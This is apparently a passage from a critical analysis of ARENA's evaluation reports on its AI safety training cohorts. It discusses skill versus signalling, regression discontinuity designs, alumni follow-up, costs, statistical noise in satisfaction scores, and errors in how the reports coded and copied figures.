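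By the end of the exchange, the author and Hindmarch disagreed about less than the post suggested. The author agreed that doing ARENA was better than not doing it, because people work much harder there than they otherwise would. They still disagreed about whether research projects would be even better. Hindmarch expected they would be for people who already knew the material, but doubted enough applicants would qualify, since people generally struggle to work through it alone. He also thought the field already had plenty of research programmes and fewer that teach skills.

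Others in the discussion had seen different benefits. An ARBOx organiser said participants rated the course 9.15 out of 10 for developing their technical skills, much higher than they rated its signalling benefits. The organiser also thought much of the course's value came from confidence, motivation and a sense of direction. One ARENA alumnus said the exercises hadn't done much to improve their research, and most valued the confidence to pursue research, the validation of being accepted, the relationships, and the people at LISA. Some of these benefits wouldn't show up in a skills test or in how an employer views a CV.

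Employers that set work tests could help separate skill from signalling by marking the tests without knowing which applicants had attended ARENA. If ARENA's alumni did better than similar applicants on these anonymous tests, skill would be the likely reason, but signalling would be more likely if they did better only when employers sifted CVs.

### Applicants just above and below the cut-off

ARENA could measure its effect on careers with a regression discontinuity design, comparing applicants it narrowly admitted with those it narrowly rejected. These applicants should be similar, so any later difference in their careers would mostly come from getting a place. Rokkanen (2015), in *Exam Schools, Ability, and the Effects of Affirmative Action*, notes that researchers can use selective admissions to identify causal effects for applicants near the admissions cutoff. The comparison wouldn't show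 how ARENA affects its strongest participants, who might have needed it less or got more out of it.

The main difficulty is numbers. Imagine that a year later, 50% of those just above the cut-off have safety jobs and 30% of those just below it do. The difference is 20 percentage points. With *n* people on each side, the margin of error for a 95% interval is roughly:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ *n* + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ *n*)

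With 30 people on each side, the margin is 24 points, so the interval runs from about −4 to +44, which is compatible with a large benefit or with none. With 120 on each side, the margin falls to 12 points and the interval runs from about 8 to 32, which would be good evidence of an effect. If ten people in each cohort were close enough to the cut-off to count, ARENA would need three cohorts to reach 30 and twelve to reach 120. At three cohorts a year, twelve would take four years.

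ARENA would also have to compare people by whether they received an offer, including those who turned it down. One person declined a place in 6.0 to take a job, and leaving such people out would distort the result. Staff would need to record a ranking before making final decisions, because if they moved the cut-off to admit a favourite, it would no longer separate similar people. Alternatively, ARENA could draw lots among the borderline applicants. Response shift wouldn't affect a count of jobs as it does self-ratings. The comparison would still combine the effects of skill and signalling, as Hindmarch's did.

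### Following people after the course

These estimates all depend on knowing what participants do later. Soon after the second run ended, O'Rourke and McDougall reported that one participant had joined an evals team at OpenAI and another had reached the final interviews at DeepMind. But ARENA hasn't published the six-month follow-up they planned, and its reports on 5.0 to 8.0 only cover the period up to the last day of each programme. ARENA does know where some alumni went. For example, Liza Tennant took part in 5.0 and was a researcher at Google DeepMind by the time she spoke to the 6.0 cohort. But alumni who come back to give talks are likely to be the ones who did well.

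ARENA could do this more systematically, as other programmes have. BlueDot Impact followed up the 342 people it accepted onto its 2022 alignment course. It used their application forms and CVs to judge where they started, then searched for them online and sent a survey in January 2024. It estimated that 18 had been working on AI safety at the start and that 123 were doing so about full-time by 2024. Of the 105 extra people, 85 had already wanted to enter the field when they applied. BlueDot believed that most of the other 20 would not have entered it without the course.

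BlueDot strengthened its estimate by recording people's plans before the course could influence them and by trying to trace everyone, including those who ignored the survey. But it had no comparison group, and the field grew a good deal in those two years, so some of the 20 might have entered it without the course. The figure of 20 is still far more informative than 123.

MATS relied on a 2024 survey, which 72 alumni of its first four programmes (46%) answered. Of those, 78% were working on alignment. Because fewer than half of the alumni replied, the true share could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, to about 90%, if all of them did. MATS asked better questions than ARENA, though. It asked whether people's publications would have happened without the programme, and whether the programme had harmed any of their outcomes. One person replied that they would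 have become a better engineer by staying in their old job. ARENA's published surveys include no similar questions about careers.

In a later survey of 123 alumni, MATS asked what had made the difference. Increased skill was the most common answer, with 32 mentions, but a stronger CV, professional connections and references from mentors together had 75. MATS warned that successful alumni were more likely to reply. MATS (2026) also combined application data with mentors' evaluations, publications and the alumni survey to study its own admissions, and ARENA could use its coding-test scores in a similar way. Follow-up can also be done within months. MATS interviewed and surveyed one 2024 group about five months after the programme and found that 61% were working full-time on AI safety.

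A third approach is to look through people's profiles, which avoids the problem of who answers a survey. One researcher did this for 647 people from nine AI safety and governance fellowships, and found that 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship. ARENA could trace rejected applicants in the same way as participants. But a job title often doesn't show whether somebody works on safety. The researcher also estimated how many alumni had stayed in the field, but acknowledged judging this by eye, without a formal definition. Profiles also can't show what people would have done without the fellowship.

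ARENA could combine these methods. Looking up all 110 participants from the last four cohorts would take about a week at 20 minutes each, and ARENA could then use a short survey to find out what the programme had changed.

### What the course costs

A reader commenting on the ARENA 4.0 report asked how much money ARENA had received, because nobody could compare it with other programmes without that figure. The reader also doubted that five weeks with all expenses paid was a cheap way to discover that AI safety isn't for you, when a weekend hackathon might do. ARENA replied that it was among the most cost-effective technical training programmes in the field. It said it was highly selective, kept costs down by paying no stipends, and had good outcomes, with four of 33 people moving straight into safety jobs and 24 more pursuing them.

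The reply included no cost figures. Its first argument could also support either side, because the strongest applicants may have the most to contribute but are also the most likely to succeed without ARENA. Cost-effectiveness depends on how many people ARENA adds to the field or makes better at their work, and the counts of four jobs and 24 plans don't measure that.

Another reader took a grant of £245,895 to be the budget for ARENA 4.0. Open Philanthropy does list a grant of that size from 2024, but describes it only as support for ARENA. For 2025, Open Philanthropy first announced £817,200 and later raised this to £845,790. Scriven's mention of a "2025 grant period" that included 7.0 suggests that the money covered several cohorts, but neither Scriven nor the funder lists them. ARENA also develops free online materials, which many more people use than attend the course, so dividing a grant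 by the number of participants would give a misleading cost per person. ARENA could give an accurate figure by publishing what it spent on each cohort, separately from its online work.

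## Comparing cohorts and interpreting satisfaction scores and written answers

Scriven often compares a cohort with earlier ones. In ARENA's report on 7.0, for example, Scriven called the skill gains "the best set of results since this group of staff started running ARENA". A claim like this needs more evidence than a claim that one cohort improved, because chance affects the figures for each cohort being compared.

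### What 26 to 29 answers can show

Even if ARENA taught two cohorts in the same way, their average gains would differ a little because the people would be different. The size of this difference depends on how many people answer and how much their gains vary. ARENA doesn't give the standard deviation, the usual measure of this variation. If we assume it is 2 points, which is plausible on a ten-point scale, about two-thirds of participants' gains would be within 2 points of the average.

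In 8.0, the average self-rating for interpretability rose by 2.7 points. With 26 people, the 95% interval is:

2.7 ± 2.06 × 2 ÷ √26 = 2.7 ± 0.8

The interval runs from about 1.9 to 3.5, so participants clearly rated themselves higher at the end. Even with a standard deviation of 3, it would run from 1.5 to 3.9.

The 29 participants in 7.0 gained 3.3 points in the same field, which is 0.6 more. The interval for that difference is:

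0.6 ± 1.96 × 2 × √(1/29 + 1/26) = 0.6 ± 1.1

The interval around the 0.6-point gap runs from −0.5 to 1.7. If the two courses were equally effective, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

Most differences between cohorts could be due to chance. Four cohorts make six pairs, so the five fields allow 30 comparisons. Only two of the gaps reach about 1.1 points, both in neural network fundamentals, where the 6.0 cohort gained 1.2 points and the next two cohorts gained 2.5 and 2.3. Chance would be likely to produce one or two gaps that large among 30, so the field ratings are poor evidence that ARENA taught any cohort better than another. Some task ratings differ by more. Confidence in designing evals rose by 4.8 points in the 5.0 cohort and 2.9 in the 7.0 cohort. That difference is probably not due to chance, but the 7.0 participants had started much nearer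 the top of the scale.

These intervals also don't account for anything that affects a whole cohort at once. Everyone in 8.0 had the same lectures and the same heatwave, so even a gap between cohorts too large to be chance might have little to do with the curriculum. Comparing many cohorts would help, but adding people to each one wouldn't solve the problem.

ARENA could easily replace the assumed standard deviation with one calculated from its survey data. The 5.0 report has two dozen charts, but a chart of each survey's answers can't show the spread of individual gains unless it matches each person's first rating to their last. ARENA came closer in its 4.0 report, where it calculated the change in each person's confidence that AI safety was the right field and gave the average, +0.6, and the number of people whose confidence fell.

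### Enjoyment and the value of the office

| Average rating out of 10 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall enjoyment | 9.3 | 8.9 | 9.7 | 8.8 |
| Value of being at LISA | 9.6 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Teaching | 9.3 | 8.7 | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| Exercises | 8.7 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 8.1 |
| Logistics | 9.5 | 9.6 | 9.7 | 9.4 |

Participants in 7.0 probably did enjoy the programme more than those in 8.0. In 7.0, 21 of 29 people (72%) rated their enjoyment 10, compared with 10 of 26 (38%) in 8.0. The 95% interval for that gap is about 9 to 59 percentage points, although choosing the best and worst cohorts to compare exaggerates the contrast. Housing may be part of the reason. ARENA put the whole 7.0 cohort in one building near the office, and participants said this helped them get to know each other. Several people in 8.0 thought a closer residence would have helped them do the same. But housing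 can't be the whole explanation, because the 5.0 participants lived in scattered Airbnbs and still rated their enjoyment at 9.3.

Averages this close to 10 depend on a few people. LISA's average fell from 9.9 in 7.0 to 9.4 in 8.0. In 7.0, 26 participants gave it 10 and the other three gave it 9. In 8.0, 21 of the 26 participants gave it 10, so the other five must have averaged about 7. The fall therefore reflects noticeably lower scores from a handful of people, rather than a slight drop across the cohort. ARENA would learn more by asking those five what went wrong than by tracking the average.

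A count of contacts would be more concrete than a rating. *Evaluation Academy* (2025), an evaluation of a British government course that teaches civil servants about evaluation, found that participants' professional networks across government had grown by an average of eight people. ARENA could ask participants, before the course and six months after it, how many people in AI safety they would feel able to ask for advice. The civil servants also did better than a control group on a knowledge test, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Evaluation Academy* attributed this to how much they already knew, and many ARENA participants also know a good deal before they start.

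### Frankness and complaints

Participants give these ratings just before they leave, which probably raises the scores. A short survey a month later would show by how much.

Staff also seem able to tell who gave which answers. The report on 6.0 says that the youngest participant, aged 18, and the oldest, aged 53, both enjoyed the course a lot and were similarly satisfied that they had met their goals. Staff could apparently match those ratings to particular people, unless the two had volunteered them. In 5.0, ARENA also knew that the two participants who rated their career confidence at 10 in the first survey were the same two who did so in the second. Calculating individual gains requires linking each person's two surveys, but participants could make this possible without giving their names by putting a code known only to them on both forms.

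Participants' complaints were more useful than their scores. In ARENA 8.0, the average rating for teaching was 8.7 and 12 people gave it 10, but around ten participants criticised the morning lectures in their written answers. The most common complaint was pace, and several people found the lectures rushed. A similar number praised the lectures, so ARENA could have learned very little from the average about what to change. The written answers also included specific suggestions, such as reading the material before the lecture or getting a short outline the evening before.

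In the same survey, four people said that crowding at LISA made it hard to concentrate, while others enjoyed the bustle. Scriven put the difference down to individual preferences. That seems hasty, since some of the complaints were about things ARENA and LISA could change, such as talks held next to the main working area. Scriven did say that ARENA would work with LISA on the problem. Someone looking only at the rating could easily have missed it, because participants rated how valuable it was to be at LISA, and a person who hated the noise could still answer 10.

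Housing is the best example of ARENA acting on its surveys. After participants in 4.0 complained about maintenance and long journeys, ARENA increased the housing budget and inspected each property before 5.0. For 7.0, it moved housing to a single building, and the feedback was overwhelmingly positive. Participants in 8.0 reported that their residence was hot and far away, but still rated the logistics at 9.4. Scriven now treats air conditioning as a requirement for summer courses.

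### Counting themes in written answers

Participants also describe the most valuable thing they gained from the programme. Staff highlight key words in each answer, look for recurring themes, and count how many people mention each theme. ARENA calls each mention a token. One answer can yield several tokens, but at most one per theme.

ARENA reported the 5.0 results as shares of respondents, but from 6.0 on it reported shares of all tokens. The table below uses the number of respondents throughout.

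| Theme | 5.0 (23 people) | 6.0 (26) | 7.0 (29) | 8.0 (26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and knowledge | 13 (57%) | 11 (42%) | 14 (48%) | 18 (69%) |
| Connections | 9 (39%) | 14 (54%) | 12 (41%) | 12 (46%) |
| Confidence | 6 (26%) | 13 (50%) | 12 (41%) | 5 (19%) |
| Career prospects | – | 5 (19%) | 6 (21%) | 4 (15%) |
| Capstone project | 1 (4%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (7%) | – |
| Carrying out projects quickly | 4 (17%) | – | – | – |
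| Learning independently | 7 (30%) | – | – | – |
| Total tokens | 40 | 46 | 46 | 39 |

The share for connections rose between 5.0 and 6.0, whether measured by people (39% to 54%) or by tokens (22.5% to 30%). The published percentages fall from 39% to 30%, which makes connections look less important, because the first is a share of people (9 of 23) and the second is a share of tokens (14 of 46). The rise could still be due to chance, since the margin of error on the 15-point increase in the share of people is about 28 points.

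The 5.0 report also contains a mistake in adding up themes. ARENA says 96% of responses named either technical skills or relationships as the most valuable gain. That is the sum of 57% for skills and 39% for connections, which is right only if nobody mentioned both. But one answer ARENA quotes under connections lists both networking and "upskilling". If staff counted that answer under both themes, the true figure is at most 21 of 23 (91%), and it would be only 57% if everyone who mentioned connections also mentioned skills. If staff counted the answer only under connections, the 96% could be correct, but they would have missed a theme that the answer plainly contains.

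The themes have also changed. Two of the 5.0 themes, carrying out projects quickly and learning independently, disappeared in 6.0, when mentions of confidence rose from 26% to 50%. Some of that rise may come from staff sorting similar answers differently. One participant in 5.0 wrote about now feeling able to take up projects, which ARENA counted under carrying out projects. In 6.0, the same answer would probably have gone under confidence. ARENA counted greater comfort with PyTorch as confidence in 5.0, but could as easily have counted it as a skill. Differences in sorting might also partly explain the apparent fall in confidence in 8.0, from 41% to 19%, and the rise in skills, from 48% to 69%.

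Scriven acknowledges that the themes overlap, but says that sorting the answers in other ways doesn't significantly change the conclusions. The reports don't show those alternatives. The main conclusion in 8.0 was that 90% of tokens concerned skills, connections or confidence, the three things ARENA promises in its mission. The figure was 82% in both 6.0 and 7.0. These percentages are weak evidence of ARENA's success, because participants were asked only about benefits, and the remaining themes, careers and capstone projects, are also benefits.

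Two people could sort the answers separately, without knowing which cohort each came from. ARENA could then publish how often they agreed, corrected for the agreement that guessing would produce:

corrected agreement = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each mark 13 of 26 answers as mentioning confidence, and they agree on 20 of the 26, or 77%. Two people marking half the answers at random would agree 50% of the time. Corrected for chance, the coders' agreement is 0.54, which would be too low to support fine comparisons between cohorts. The four cohorts wrote only 104 answers, so two coders could sort them all again with one fixed list of themes in a day or two.

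### How strong each cohort was

Scriven took the high starting ratings in ARENA 7.0 as a sign of a strong cohort, but attributed the low ones in 8.0 to modesty among doctoral researchers from other fields. Scriven also noted that 8.0 was the programme's most competitive and most academically senior cohort.

Participants' later views of their first ratings give the modesty explanation some support, but other explanations are possible. Only four people in 8.0 had worked as software engineers for more than a year, and the cohort's starting rating for PyTorch was 4.3, the lowest of the four cohorts. Epidemiologists and particle physicists may have used PyTorch less, in which case their low ratings were accurate. The 5.0 cohort had almost as many doctoral researchers (11 of 28, compared with 12 of 26 in 8.0) but rated its knowledge of neural networks higher, at 6.8 compared with 5.7.

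Much of the difference may be due to chance. If starting ratings also have a standard deviation of about 2, the margin of error for a gap between these two cohorts is about 1.1 points. Their starting ratings differed by 1.0 in reinforcement learning and 0.8 in evals, both within that margin. Scriven says the 8.0 cohort also started lower in interpretability, but the published average is 3.7 for both.

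The 7.0 cohort's starting self-ratings are no better evidence of ability. That cohort rated itself higher than the 6.0 cohort did in reinforcement learning and evals, but lower in neural network fundamentals and PyTorch. Scriven noticed that some participants already knew a lot of reinforcement learning, which would raise the average rating in that subject whether or not they were unusually able. ARENA could check both explanations by comparing starting ratings with coding-test scores, separately for people with and without a doctoral background.

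In the reports on 5.0, 6.0 and 7.0, ARENA said that participants' ratings of the exercises and teaching helped it assess their calibre, and that high scores partly reflected that calibre. By that reasoning, the lower scores in 8.0 would have counted against the participants. Scriven dropped this weaker argument in the report on 8.0, where ARENA says instead that the ratings help it assess participants' experience, which is what they measure.

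### Copied figures and missing data

Besides the starting ratings carried over from 5.0 to 6.0, a few errors make the cohorts harder to compare:

- In the 6.0 report, ARENA describes a teaching score of 8.7 as the highest it had recorded, but soon afterwards gives the 5.0 score as 9.3.
- In the 7.0 report, ARENA gives the 6.0 enjoyment score as 8.7. It was 8.9, so the improvement was 0.8 points, not 1.0.
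- That report also refers to 27 respondents on one question, although 29 people took the survey. Two people may have skipped it, or the number may come from 6.0, which had 27 participants.

The sentence about teaching in the 6.0 report is almost identical to the one in the 5.0 report, apart from the number. Scriven seems to have used each report as a template for the next, which probably explains the teaching error and others like it. A single spreadsheet covering every cohort, with the number of people who answered each question, would prevent most of these mistakes and keep the denominators the same.

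Publishing the answers would help more, but removing names wouldn't make them anonymous. The 8.0 cohort had one software engineer and one cybersecurity practitioner, and anybody who had been on the course could identify them in a list that included jobs. ARENA could instead publish a small grid for each skill, showing how many people moved from each first rating to each last one. Readers could use it to calculate the standard deviation of the gains, see whether anyone's rating fell, and check how many people were near the top of the scale, but they couldn't follow one person from skill to skill. If even a grid would identify somebody, ARENA could still publish the standard deviation. It could include either in the report on its ninth run, scheduled for October and November 2026, without adding a question to the survey.
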